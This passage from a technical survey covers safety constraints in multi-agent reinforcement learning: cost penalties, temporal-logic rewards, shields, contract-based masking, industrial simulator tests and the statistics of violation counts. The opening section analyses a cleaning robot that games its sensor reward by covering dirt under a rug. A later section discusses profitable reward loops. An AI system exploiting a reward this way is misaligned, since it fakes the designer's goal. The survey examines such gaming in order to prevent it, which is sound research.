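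Osei then added a cost of 1 for each patch covered and 1 for dirt still in the robot's hold when the episode ends. The second agent covered no patches and delivered two of the four. Osei calls the method constrained reinforcement learning, but it uses a hand-set penalty like those in the smart factory, because Osei kept the weight on the cost at 2.0 throughout training and set no limit on the cost.

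The penalty was also not enough by itself. An agent exploring at random easily finds the rug but rarely completes the sequence of picking up dirt, driving to the bin and dropping it. Osei therefore recorded 20 episodes of proper cleaning and drew half of every training batch from them. In an earlier version, newer data gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the agent moved back towards its old behaviour although the penalty was still in place. The first agent had no demonstrations and trained for 500 episodes instead of 800, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's contribution.

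Osei proves an exact relation for this environment. Over any episode,

gain in sensor count = patches delivered + cost

Every patch that stops looking dirty has reached the bin, disappeared under a rug or stayed in the robot's hold, and the cost counts the last two cases. If the designer ends the episode or blocks actions that would add to the cost once it reaches a cap K, the number of deliveries is at least the gain in sensor count minus K in every episode, not just on average. Osei did not train an agent with such a cap.

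The second agent had a gain of 3, two deliveries and a cost of 1. Since it covered nothing, it must have ended the episode with undelivered dirt, although Osei describes its behaviour as free of abandonment. Discounting may explain why it left dirt undelivered. With γ = 0.95, a penalty of 2 at the end of a 40-step episode is worth about 0.27 at the start, less than the reward of 1 for picking up dirt. The network's inputs also don't include the time, so the robot can't detect when the episode is about to end.

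Subtracting the cost from the sensor count, with a weight of 1, leaves exactly the number of deliveries, which is the true goal. A designer who can write down this cost already knows enough to reward deliveries directly. If the robot could also push dirt into a corner that the sensor does not cover, the count would rise while the cost stayed at zero, and even a hard cap on the cost would not stop the robot.

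## Requirements written in temporal logic, as rewards and as action filters

The penalties and costs in the previous sections mostly count events that are visible in a single step, such as a collision. Other requirements depend on the order of events. For example, a robot may have to stay still from the time a siren sounds once until a later all-clear. If it moves in between, it breaks the rule, but that step looks like any other. Temporal logic is a notation for writing such rules so that a program can check a run against them. Designers can compute a reward from a temporal-logic formula or use the formula to build a shield, a component that blocks or replaces actions that would break the rule.

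### Two factory rules as formulas

A formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) is true or false of a whole run. It combines facts about single steps with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "if … then" (→) and operators for time:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G p | p holds at every step from now on |
| F p | p holds now or at some later step |
| X p | p holds at the next step |
| p U q | q holds at some point, and p holds at every step before that |
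| p W q | The same, except that q may never happen if p holds forever |

In temporal logic, the rule "never two robots in one cell" becomes G ¬(two robots in one cell). In the smart factory, the rule can apply only to cells with room for one robot, because all the robots start together at the entry.

The rule "after an emergency signal, stay still until it clears" becomes

G (siren → (still W all-clear))

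With U instead of W, a run in which the all-clear never comes would break the rule even if the robot stood still throughout.

A program can translate such a formula into an automaton. This one needs three states:

| Current state | What happens in the step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | No siren | Normal |
| Normal | Siren, robot stays still | Frozen |
| Normal | Siren, robot moves | Broken |
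| Frozen | All-clear | Normal |
| Frozen | No all-clear, robot stays still | Frozen |
| Frozen | No all-clear, robot moves | Broken |
| Broken | Anything | Broken |

Assume that the robot hears the siren before it picks its action, and that the siren and the all-clear never sound in the same step. A run might then go as follows:

| Step | Sound | Robot | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Moves | Normal |
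| 2 | Siren | Stays | Frozen |
| 3 | None | Stays | Frozen |
| 4 | All-clear | Moves | Normal |
| 5 | Siren | Stays | Frozen |
| 6 | None | Moves | Broken |
| 7 | All-clear | Stays | Broken |

In steps 1 and 6, the robot receives no signal and moves. Only the automaton's state distinguishes the permitted move from the forbidden one. In Ritz and colleagues' simulation, robots must freeze while the signal is active, so the simpler formula G (signal → still) would be enough.

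Both factory rules are safety rules, which means that every violation happens at a definite step and nothing afterwards can undo it. "The robots eventually finish the order", or F finished, is a liveness rule. The robots could still finish later, however long they have been idle, so they never break the rule at a definite step. A deadline removes this difficulty, because robots that have not finished by step 50 break the rule "finish within 50 steps" at that step.

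### Rewards from a shared automaton

*Logic-based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (ElSayed-Aly and Feng, 2022) uses one automaton to reward a whole team. Some of the automaton's states or transitions are accepting, and a run satisfies the temporal logic formula if it keeps returning to them. At each step, after the agents act, the automaton updates its state from the events they all observed. Every agent receives a positive reward when the automaton reaches an accepting state or transition, and a large negative reward when it enters a trap state such as "Broken".

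Their software builds on a single-agent scheme that gives a reward of 1 − γ_B for each accepting visit, where γ_B is the discount factor for those visits. With the paper's value of 0.99, an endless series of accepting visits has a return of 0.01 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ⋯) = 1, and a run that never accepts has a return of 0. The expected return therefore approximates the probability of satisfying the formula, and the designer has no weights to balance between requirements.

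Each agent learns from its own state and the automaton's state. On a 25-cell grid with a seven-state automaton, each agent has 25 × 7 = 175 combinations to learn, regardless of the number of agents. A table of the joint positions of two agents and the automaton's state would have 25 × 25 × 7 = 4,375 combinations. Because the agents share the automaton's state, each can also detect that a teammate has finished part of the task, even if it cannot see the teammate.

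ElSayed-Aly and Feng tested the method with Q-learning agents in small grids where a fifth of moves did not go as intended. In one task, two agents had to press two buttons at the same time before going to their goals. The comparison agents received a reward of 2 for pressing together and 10 for reaching a goal, so they could gain by skipping the buttons. In a second task, the agents had to collect two flags in order and then reach two goals. The agents with the automaton converged, but the comparison agents did not, even with extra training. In a third task, where the agents had to meet before moving on, both methods converged, and the automaton gave the higher average.

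The size of the advantage is uncertain because the researchers rescaled each method's returns separately to a range from 0 to 1, so the curves don't measure the same quantity. Counting the episodes in which the agents completed the task in the right order would have been a fairer comparison.

The wording of a formula also affects learning. One version of the button rule produced an automaton with a single accepting transition, so agents received either the full reward or none, which brought back the sparse reward problem. A second version had five accepting transitions, and agents learned better from it. The second version is no stricter than the first and may accept additional runs, so a designer who rewrites a formula to speed up learning must check that it still expresses the requirement.

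ElSayed-Aly and Feng assume that one agent's actions never affect where another agent can go. This is a more serious limit for factories, where two robots in a narrow passage would violate the assumption. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hammond, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2021) offers stronger theory. Its algorithm, Almanac, handles several formulas at once and is proven to be correct and to converge, including with function approximation.

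### Rewards for how well a run satisfies a rule

An automaton tracks whether a rule holds, but not by how much. Signal temporal logic (STL) describes continuous quantities such as distance and speed, and its operators can have time limits. For example, Zheng and colleagues write "no collision between the payload and an obstacle" as a formula that must hold throughout the time interval from 0 to 5.

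STL also assigns each run a number called its robustness. As *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) defines it, a positive value means that the run satisfies the formula, and the size of the value measures how strongly. The calculation follows the structure of the formula:

- A basic condition has a margin. If robots must stay 0.5 metres apart, the margin is their distance minus 0.5.
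- "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, and "eventually" takes the largest.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

Suppose two robots must stay at least 0.5 metres apart. If they are 2.0, 1.2, 0.7 and 0.9 metres apart in successive steps, the margins are 1.5, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.4, and the robustness is the smallest of these, 0.2. If the third distance were 0.3 metres, the robustness would be −0.2.

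The factory's weighted sum lets finished work offset collisions. Under the scheme r5, the reward of 1.0 for a finished task exceeds the combined penalty of 0.8 for two collisions. A reward based on robustness instead takes the lowest score among the requirements, so a run that violates the distance rule by 0.2 metres scores at most −0.2, however much work the robots finish. But the choice of units still acts like a weight. If the designer measures distance in centimetres, the same violation scores −20 and can outweigh a violation of another rule that would otherwise have determined the score.

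The minimum also makes learning harder. In the example, only the third step determines the score, so improving any other step does not raise it. Zheng and colleagues replace the minimum and maximum with smooth approximations so that their algorithm can calculate how each state affects the result. They use the robustness in a constraint rather than as the agents' main reward.

### Rules that relate several agents' runs

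Some requirements concern how one agent's run relates to another's. *HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) gives the example of a firefighter and a medic on a 3-by-3 grid. Three cells are burning, and two cells, one of them burning, contain victims. The agents must stay within two cells of each other, and the medic may not enter a burning cell until the firefighter has put out the fire.

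A hand-written reward might give 50 points for each fire and 10 for each victim, and deduct 100 for a broken rule. Hsu and colleagues argue that the firefighter then takes the best route for fighting fires, while the medic wastes time pacing back and forth to stay in range. Their method, HypRL, starts from a formula in HyperLTL, an extension of LTL that can refer to several runs at once. The formula requires that for every run of the firefighter there is a run of the medic such that the two together meet all the requirements. For example, the part about cell f is (the medic is not in f) U (the firefighter is in f).

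HypRL has three steps:

1. It replaces "there exists a run of the medic" with a function that takes the firefighter's run and returns a suitable run for the medic. Logicians call this Skolemisation.
2. It calculates the robustness of the two runs together.
3. It trains the agents with a standard algorithm such as DQN or PPO, using the robustness of the runs so far as the reward at each step.

Because of the first step, the medic's policy must track what the firefighter has done so far, which requires communication or a good view of the firefighter.

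The following results come from the wildfire task after 5,000 training episodes:

| Average steps | PPO, hand-written reward | PPO with HypRL |
|---|---|---|
| All fires out, 3-by-3 grid | 33 | 19 |
| All victims rescued, 3-by-3 grid | 787 | 144 |
| All fires out, 5-by-5 grid | 63 | 60 |
| All victims rescued, 5-by-5 grid | Timed out | 8,058 |

HypRL was clearly better at rescuing victims, but neither method learned the task well. Without the fire and distance rules, the medic could visit both victims on the smaller grid in five moves. Hsu and colleagues prove that policies that maximise their objective also maximise the probability of satisfying the formula, but training may not find such policies.

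### How a shield works

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. With masking, it removes the unsafe actions, and the agent chooses among the rest. In the "Frozen" state of the siren automaton, the mask would leave only "do nothing" until the all-clear. With replacement, the agent chooses from all actions, and the shield swaps an unsafe action for a safe one before it takes effect.

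*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) uses a filter that replaces unsafe actions. Before training, the designer supplies a safety formula and a coarse model of the environment, which needs to cover only what can lead to a violation. For example, to prevent collisions between two robots in a row of six cells, the model can track just the distance between them.

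A program then combines the model and the formula's automaton into a game between the environment and the shield. It computes the winning region, the set of states from which the shield can keep the system safe forever. One way to find this set is to start with all the safe states, discard those from which no action is certain to lead to another remaining state, and repeat until nothing changes. The shield blocks any action that could lead out of the region, including actions that would cause a collision only later. For example, if a robot needs two steps to stop, a position one step from a wall at full speed lies outside the region.

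In the row of six cells, suppose the left robot stays put and the right robot tries to enter the left robot's cell. The shield changes the right robot's action to "stay" and gives that robot a penalty of 1, so that it learns not to propose such moves. The shield leaves the left robot's action unchanged because it changes as few agents' actions as possible.

### Central and factored shields

A central shield checks the joint action of the whole team. The computation needed to build it grows exponentially with the number of agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build one for more than two agents in their grid maps.

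Their factored shields divide the map instead. Each shield covers a block of 3 by 3 cells and checks whichever agents are inside. An agent can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it, and otherwise stays in its cell. Because either shield may block the crossing, no other agent may enter that cell until the agent has left. The researchers divided the maps by hand. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes a later variant, dynamic shields, which merge when agents come close to each other.

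The researchers first tried to prevent collisions with penalties alone. As they raised the penalty, independent Q-learning agents took longer to reach their targets but still collided. On two of the four maps, the agents learned to give up on the targets. CQ-learning, in which agents consider each other only where they detect conflicts, did better but still had collisions.

The table shows the average steps to finish, with average collisions in brackets, for two CQ-learning agents after 1,000 training episodes. The last two columns come from Hsu and colleagues, who later tested HypRL on the same maps and reran the shielding method.

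| Map | No shield | Central shield | Factored shield | Shield, later rerun | HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 8.7 (0.4) | 7.0 (0) | 7.3 (0) | 17.4 (0) | 7.6 (0.25) |
| Pentagon | 11.0 (0.2) | 12.1 (0) | 13.2 (0) | 75.2 (0) | 11.9 (0.53) |
| MIT | 42.9 (0.9) | 28.4 (0) | 30.0 (0) | 33.5 (0) | 23.2 (0) |
| SUNY | 14.0 (0.3) | 12.0 (0) | 14.0 (0) | 11.5 (0) | 12.5 (0) |

The shields prevented every collision, and the central shield made the agents faster on three maps. Hsu and colleagues conclude that shielding avoids collisions but adds many steps. They base this on their rerun, in which the shielded agents were far slower on two maps than in the original study. Compared with the original figures, HypRL is clearly faster only on the MIT map. It also allowed collisions on two maps, although its formula forbids them.

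With factored shields, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could also train teams of four. During 20,000 training episodes in two navigation tasks, unshielded teams had about 207 collisions in the first task and 14,419 in the second, while shielded teams had none. In the second task, however, the shielded team earned less reward than the unshielded team.

### When one agent's safe actions depend on another's

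Robots that act without a central controller need shields that work separately. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show the difficulty with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Think of 1 as entering a narrow passage and 0 as waiting:

| | Agent 2 picks 0 | Agent 2 picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 picks 0** | Safe | Safe |
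| **Agent 1 picks 1** | Safe and best for the team | Unsafe |

Whether agent 1 may enter depends on what agent 2 does in the same step. A central shield can permit all three safe combinations and block only the one where both agents enter. If each agent has a separate mask that must be safe whatever the other does, both masks must remove the option to enter. Both agents then wait, which rules out the best combination.

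A contract solves this by assigning each agent an obligation that the others can rely on. If agent 2 has the obligation "always pick 0", its mask contains only 0, and agent 1's mask can contain both 0 and 1, because either choice is safe without any communication. In a real passage, the obligation would be temporary, such as "wait until the other robot is out".

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses a different method to build masks that need no communication. As Adalat and colleagues describe it, the algorithm starts from one safe joint action and adds actions to each agent's mask as long as every combination stays safe. In the example, it could start with both agents waiting and add "enter" for agent 1. It could not then add "enter" for agent 2. If it began with agent 2 instead, only agent 2 could enter. The masks would still be safe, but the team would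 lose its best option.

Adalat and colleagues therefore certify many contracts and select among them during training. For each candidate, a program checks that the obligations together imply the team's safety rule. It then builds an automaton for each obligation and combines these with a model of the environment. Next, it discards every state in which no set of separate masks keeps all permitted combinations of actions safe. If the starting state remains, the contract goes into a library. Each agent can rely on the others' obligations without circular reasoning because the program checks the whole set at once.

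During training, a selection algorithm tries the certified contracts and favours those under which the team has recently received more reward. It changes contracts only between episodes, so safety does not depend on which contract it chooses. The team can reach the best safe return only if the library contains a contract that permits the best policy, and the researchers do not prove that the algorithm will settle on that contract.

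They tested the method in six environments, with three runs of a million steps for each setting. In one of them, Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs to a goal. The safety rule requires the runner to always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Without contracts, a teammate could step off a plate at any moment, so the runner's mask keeps it out of both doorways. When contracts oblige the teammates to stay on the plates, the runner can go through.

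In three of the six environments, including this one, no ordinary separate shields could enforce the chosen rule. In the other three, teams using contracts earned more reward than teams using ordinary separate shields, and came close to the performance of a centrally controlled shielded team. The standard set-ups have only two or three learning agents, and the search already covered up to 12,001 candidate contracts, so the experiments don't show that the method would work for a factory with eight robots.

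### Do shields leave robots stuck?

Ritz and colleagues object that blocking single moves gives robots no reason to take turns, so the robots may deadlock. They also warn that restricting actions may become infeasible in complex teams.

Shielded agents still learn from a reward for finishing, which they miss if they jam, so the objection would be decisive only if the shield replaced that reward. In the 2021 tests, shielded pairs reached their targets without collisions. These tests are only weak evidence about larger teams, and the agents still took random actions 5 per cent of the time, which can free a jammed pair.

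The smart factory simulator already works like a simple replacement shield for collisions, because it cancels any move into a full cell. Teams of eight robots still learned to do their work under r1, which has no collision penalty. So combining blocked moves with a task reward did not generally leave the robots stuck, though the averages could hide occasional jams.

The objection does hold for separate masks that account for every action a teammate might take. In the passage example, both agents wait forever, and no reward can change that because the masks block the action each agent needs. Contracts prevent this kind of deadlock by requiring one agent to give way.

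A designer can also forbid deadlock directly. In Adalat and colleagues' railway test, two trains meet on a single track, and the safety rule is that no train is ever in deadlock. The shield must therefore keep the trains out of every position from which deadlock is unavoidable. Such a rule could have prevented the deadlock between the two robots in the doorway, provided the model included the fact that they can block each other.

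Even this rule does not guarantee progress, because two trains can wait in separate sidings without being in deadlock. Rules with deadlines can also require progress. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) enforces such rules throughout learning, including rules that require periodic recharging and timed visits to places or moving targets.

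### Shields that allow some risk

All these shields forbid unsafe actions outright, which is too strict when the specification permits limited risk. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives an example in which the expected cost may be at most 0.5. The best policy takes a risky action half the time, for an expected cost and an expected reward of 0.5 each, but a classic shield would block that action completely.

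Their method gives the agent a risk budget and learns to estimate the lowest cost that can follow each action. If the expected cost of the agent's plan exceeds the budget, the shield sometimes substitutes the safest action. Suppose the expected cost is 0.8 for the plan and 0.2 for the safest action, and the budget is 0.5. Ignoring discounting, the shield follows the plan with probability 0.5 and takes the safest action otherwise, since 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

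This shield needs no model of the environment, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the learned cost estimate. Like constrained learning, it limits only the average cost.

### What each use needs and guarantees

| | Reward from a formula | Shield that forbids violations |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the environment | Not needed, but the system must detect the events in the formula | Needed for everything that can lead to a violation |
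| Growth with the team | One shared automaton is enough, though learning gets harder | Exponential for a central shield, less for shields that each cover part of the map or team |
| "Eventually finish" | The reward can encourage it | Enforceable only with a deadline |
| Violations during training | Expected, since agents learn from them | None, if the model and formula are correct |
| Violations after training | Usually fewer, but possible | None, on the same condition |

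If a robot's sensors report another robot's position one step late, a shield whose model assumes current positions may permit a collision. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends shields to handle delayed observations.

Both uses also depend on the formula being correct. A designer might write the siren rule as G (siren → still) and forget the part about the all-clear. A robot could then freeze for one step and then drive on during the emergency. The shield would permit this, and a reward based on the same formula would score it as compliant.

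In the smart factory, the freeze rule is the easiest to shield. Whether a robot obeys depends only on the signal and its own action, so each robot needs only a small mask that blocks every action except "do nothing" while the signal is active. The mask does not get more complicated as the team grows, and it needs no penalty weight. It would also have worked from the first episode, unlike the penalty that rx phases in. The collision rule is much harder to shield for eight robots because it depends on several robots' moves at once.

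## Compliance tests in other industrial simulations

Other groups have tested learning agents in simulated recycling plants, warehouses and railways. Few rely on penalties alone, as Ritz and colleagues did in the smart factory. Most block forbidden actions, limit a cost or train the agents to imitate a planner, and each group measures compliance differently.

### A recycling plant with two agents

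*Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (Maus, Atamna and Glasmachers, 2025) simulates a plant that sorts waste and presses it into bales. Material arrives on a belt, a sorting machine distributes it among five containers, and two presses empty the containers. The contents of each container should reach a set purity, the presses should produce whole bales, and a busy press cannot take another load.

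One agent controls the sorting machine by switching between two sensor modes. Its reward depends on how far the containers' purity is, on average, above or below their thresholds. The other agent controls the presses. At each step it does nothing or sends one of the five containers to one of the two presses, giving it 11 possible actions. It gains most by pressing a whole number of bales, and at every step it also receives a reward that grows with how full the containers are.

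Because the purity reward uses an average, a container above its purity threshold can offset one below. If one of the five containers is 5 points above its threshold, another is 5 points below and the rest are exactly at theirs, the agent earns the same as if all five had met the requirement. The total reward therefore doesn't show whether every container was pure enough, and Maus and colleagues report no separate count of violations.

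The study compared the two specialised agents with one central agent that makes both decisions, has 2 × 11 = 22 actions and receives the sum of both rewards. Every agent was trained with and without action masking. Without a mask, an attempt to use a busy press has no effect and wastes the step. When both presses are busy, 10 of the pressing agent's 11 actions and 20 of the central agent's 22 are such attempts. The comparison also included a rule-based controller, which favours the most common material on the belt and presses the fullest container as soon as a press is free.

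| Average reward | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based controller | Highest, clearly positive | Highest |
| Two specialised agents | Negative, but the best of the learned policies | Positive |
| One central agent | Negative | Positive, slightly above the specialised agents |
| Random actions | Lowest | Lowest |

Maus and colleagues conclude that specialisation matters less once masking has simplified the choice of actions. However, each agent trained for 100,000 steps, so the specialised pair had twice as much training in total as the central agent. Every training run also used the same random seed, so the ten test episodes measure how much the results vary with the incoming material, but not how much they would vary across training runs with different seeds.

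Another result is hard to explain by masking. The learned sorting agent, paired with the rule-based press controller, scored negatively without masking and improved with it. But the sorting agent has only two modes to choose from and the rule already waits for a free press, so a mask seems to have had little to remove. Chance differences between training runs may account for part of the improvement.

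### Warehouse robots

In RWARE, a simulated warehouse, robots fetch requested shelves and deliver them to a goal. *Runtime Verification-Based Safe MARL for Optimized Safety Policy Generation for Multi-Robot Systems* (Liu and Li, 2024) uses it to test a method for automated guided vehicles that combines verification with constrained learning.

The method first builds a model of the robots and their safety constraints. A model checker, a program that tests whether a formula holds in every possible run of the model, then searches for violations. If it finds one, it returns a counterexample, a sequence of states and actions that breaks the rule. The method refines the model by splitting states or removing unsafe ones, and checks again until the model meets all the requirements or cannot be refined further. The agents then train with SCPO, a constrained learning algorithm that resembles MACPO.

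For two robots, the model checker returned three results:

- The highest achievable probability of reaching the target is 1.
- The lowest achievable expected total, presumably of safety costs, is 0.
- The lowest possible probability of F safe, meaning that the robots are in a safe state now or later, is 1.

These results are weaker than they look. The cost and the target appear in separate queries, so one strategy might reach the target while a different one, such as standing still, avoids all cost. The third formula is satisfied immediately if the robots start in a safe state, even if they collide later. A rule against collisions would normally use G safe, which requires safety at every step. The third result would be stronger if "safe" meant that a run had finished without a violation.

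Liu and Li also compared SCPO with three algorithms that have no safety constraint. The following counts appear to be safety violations:

| Training steps | SCPO | Shared experience (SEAC) | Shared network (SNAC) | Independent agents (IAC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3 | 15 | 18 | 23 |
| 30 million | 1 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 50 million | 0 | 10 | 15 | 18 |
| 80 million | 0 | 7 | 12 | 15 |

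The counts for the other algorithms fell too, perhaps because violations also delay deliveries. These figures support adding a constraint to training, but they don't show whether a constraint works better than a well-chosen penalty.

Adalat and colleagues used RWARE to test the contract shields described in the previous section. Their rule applies when an unloaded robot in a queue is directly in front of a robot carrying a requested shelf. The unloaded robot breaks the rule if it is still there after both have acted. The robots earn reward only for deliveries, with no penalty for blocking, so the shield alone enforces the rule.

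Ordinary separate shields cannot enforce this rule because in some positions they would leave the blocking robot with no permitted action. The search for contracts considered 1,369 candidates and certified 16. Excluding that search, training took 0.96 hours per run with contracts and 0.90 hours for the same algorithm without a shield.

Some developers of larger systems also consider penalties insufficient. *HiRAD* (2026), which presents a routing system for warehouse vehicles, describes an earlier method, PRIMAL, as the only one based on reinforcement learning that supports over 1,000 vehicles. It describes PRIMAL as having limited practical use, partly because PRIMAL penalises collisions instead of ruling them out.

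### Trains

The railway simulator Flatland also allows tests with many more agents than the smart factory does. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues, 2026) used it with 7 to 80 trains, which could break down for 20 to 50 steps. The paper's system, Maze-Flatland, splits control of each train between two policies. One decides when the train enters the network, and the other decides at each switch whether it follows its planned route, takes another one or stops.

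The policies learn by imitating a search program that plans ahead in the simulator, not from shaped rewards. Before training, the researchers discard the records of trains that never arrived. Masks remove moves that are impossible at a train's current position.

With 80 trains, about half reached their destinations, and an average of at most four per episode (5 per cent) ended in a deadlock. Castagna and colleagues report that nearly twice as many trains arrived as under the simple heuristics and the earlier learned policy they compared. With 7 or 10 trains, a classical planner that assigns routes in order of priority brought the most trains to their destinations.

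The deadlock rate is low partly because some trains never departed, and a train outside the network cannot block others. If 40 of the 80 trains arrive and 4 are in deadlock, the other 36 have either not departed or not finished. If none of those 36 departed, 4 of the 44 trains that did are in deadlock, or about 9 per cent. Castagna and colleagues report cancellations alongside deadlocks, so readers can see this effect, which they cannot in the smart factory's emergency experiment.

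Another experiment replaced each policy with a greedy rule. With greedy departures, deadlocks in dense traffic rose to about the level of a fully greedy system. Holding trains back was therefore essential to compliance, even though it reduced the number of trains in service.

Adalat and colleagues also used Flatland for their test with two trains, but on a grid of only 7 by 3 cells and for at most 12 steps. The trains received a bonus of 5 for arriving and a penalty of 5 for a deadlock. The unshielded teams therefore learned from a shaped penalty, while contracts ruled out deadlock for the shielded teams.

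### What can be compared

| Test | Simulator and agents | Requirement | Means of enforcement | Measure of compliance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maus and colleagues | Recycling plant, two agents or one | Pure containers, whole bales, no use of a busy press | Reward, with or without masking | Reward only | Masking helped, but a fixed rule scored higher |
| Liu and Li | RWARE, two robots in the verified model | Safety rules and a cost limit | Model checking and constrained learning | Counts during training | 0 from 50 million steps |
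| Adalat and colleagues, warehouse | RWARE, two robots | Do not block a loaded robot in the queue | Contract shields | Proof, with violation curves | No violation possible in the model |
| Adalat and colleagues, rail | Flatland, two trains | No deadlock | Contract shields and a penalty | Proof, with violation curves | No violation possible in the model |
| Castagna and colleagues | Flatland, 7 to 80 trains | Arrive without deadlock | Imitation of a search, with masking | Shares of trains in deadlock, cancelled and arrived | At most 5% in deadlock, about half arrived with 80 trains |

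Comparisons within a single study are the most reliable because the methods are tested on the same task. Adalat and colleagues come closest to making the comparison that the smart factory study lacks. They ran unconstrained, constrained and shielded learners on the same tasks, but they report violations only as curves.

The table cannot be used to rank the methods across studies. Liu and Li observed their zero in trained agents, while Adalat and colleagues proved theirs for a model. Even two tests in the same simulator can differ greatly in difficulty. When Castagna and colleagues reran two earlier methods in Flatland, both did worse than in their original papers. The original tests included slower trains, which spread the traffic over a longer period. At a constant speed, about 64 of the 80 trains were active at once, compared with a peak of about 46 when speeds varied.

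### What a violation count establishes

A violation count estimates how often a defined event happens under the conditions of the test. A count of zero doesn't mean the rate is zero, because a rare violation may not have occurred yet.

Suppose a team completes 1,000 independent episodes without a violation, and let p be the probability of a violation in any one episode. The probability of 1,000 clean episodes is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence, set this probability to 5 per cent:

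(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If the true violation rate were above 0.3 per cent, a test of this length would have no violations less than 5 per cent of the time. The test therefore supports only the claim that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent. A factory that runs 1,000 such episodes a day could still have violations in about three of them every day. For violation-free tests with other large numbers of episodes, the upper limit on the rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of episodes.

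| Episodes without a violation | Upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |

*Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) reports eight simulated runs with 16 warehouse robots and no logged collisions. By this calculation, up to 31 per cent of such runs could contain a collision. Long runs give the robots many chances to collide, so the result may be more impressive when measured per hour of operation than per run.

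The calculation uses the number of independent opportunities to break the rule, which may be smaller than the number of episodes. If an emergency signal sounds in only one episode out of ten, 1,000 episodes test the freeze rule about 100 times, and the limit rises to about 3 per cent. If the simulator and the policy are both deterministic and every episode starts in the same state, all 1,000 episodes are identical and count as one. Agents in the same episode are not independent either. One jam can stop many trains, so 50 episodes with 80 trains each do not provide 4,000 independent trials.

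The limit also applies only to the policy and conditions tested, not to a retrained network, a larger team or a new layout. A designer who tries 20 networks and reports only the one with no violations has to test that network again on fresh episodes, because its result may have been luck.

A shield is proven to prevent violations in the model, so counting violations in the simulator is a way to check for mistakes in the shield's design. Even one violation would reveal an error in the model or the program.

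### Evaluation steps proposed in 2026

Counting violations in the training environment can miss weaknesses in the reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) proposes tests for these weaknesses, mainly for rewards that change during training. It says the tests should report separately whether shaping preserves the intended optimum, whether learning stays stable, and whether the source of the shaping signal remains accurate in the situations the agents reach. A potential-based form helps only with preserving the intended optimum.

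Testing on held-out states means starting the agents in situations they did not meet in training. In a factory, these could be new layouts, different team sizes or signals at unusual moments. A team that has memorised one way through a narrow passage may do well in every training episode but fail in these tests.

In one kind of test, the designer deliberately gives the agents misleading guidance and measures how much their performance on the real task suffers. Devlin and Kudenko did this in the coordination game with a potential that favoured mismatches. An ordinary penalty needs a different interpretation, because it is part of the objective, and agents that follow a wrong penalty are learning correctly. The designer could instead halve or double each weight to see how large an error the system tolerates.

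A profitable cycle is a loop of actions that the agents can repeat for a net gain, such as the circles ridden by the bicycle agent. In a small simulator, a program can list every move with its reward and search for loops whose total reward is positive. In the recycling plant, this search would flag the reward for full containers, because the pressing agent can earn it while doing nothing. This may not be a fault, since the designers wanted to keep plenty of material in the plant, but they would have to check that pressing still earns more reward than waiting.

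Bahrpeyma also asks for a baseline without shaping, the best fixed shaping signal, and a version of the method with its changes switched off. For the smart factory's rx, that version would keep the starting weights for all 5,000 episodes. Researchers should compare the shaped return with an independent measure of the goal throughout training. If they store old transitions in a replay memory, they should also explain how they handle rewards that have since changed. One option is to change the reward only at fixed points and empty the memory each time, though this discards usable experience.

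Bahrpeyma does not check existing studies against this list. The industrial tests carried out only some of the steps:

| Step | Tests that carried it out |
|---|---|
| Held-out conditions | Maus and colleagues, with ten new random seeds; Castagna and colleagues, with up to 80 trains after training on at most 50 |
| A measure of compliance separate from the reward | Liu and Li; Adalat and colleagues; Castagna and colleagues |
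| Several training runs | Adalat and colleagues, with three |
| Search for counterexamples | Liu and Li, in their model |

Maus and colleagues, Adalat and colleagues, and Castagna and colleagues do not report testing a deliberately wrong signal or looking for profitable cycles. This matters less for Castagna and colleagues, whose policies imitate a search instead of maximising a shaped reward. In Adalat and colleagues' tests, the certificates protect the safety rule whatever the reward, but they do not protect the quality of the work. Ritz and colleagues did not look for profitable cycles in the smart factory either.

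### From simulation to real plants

The recycling, warehouse and rail tests give no evidence on whether compliance carries over to a real plant. Maus and colleagues left out sensor noise and physical randomness, which they consider central to real industrial processes. They add that plants still mostly use hand-written rules, which are reliable and easy to interpret, and that reinforcement learning rarely performs well enough for production. Castagna and colleagues assume that trains exchange information without errors and that staff and spare vehicles are always available.

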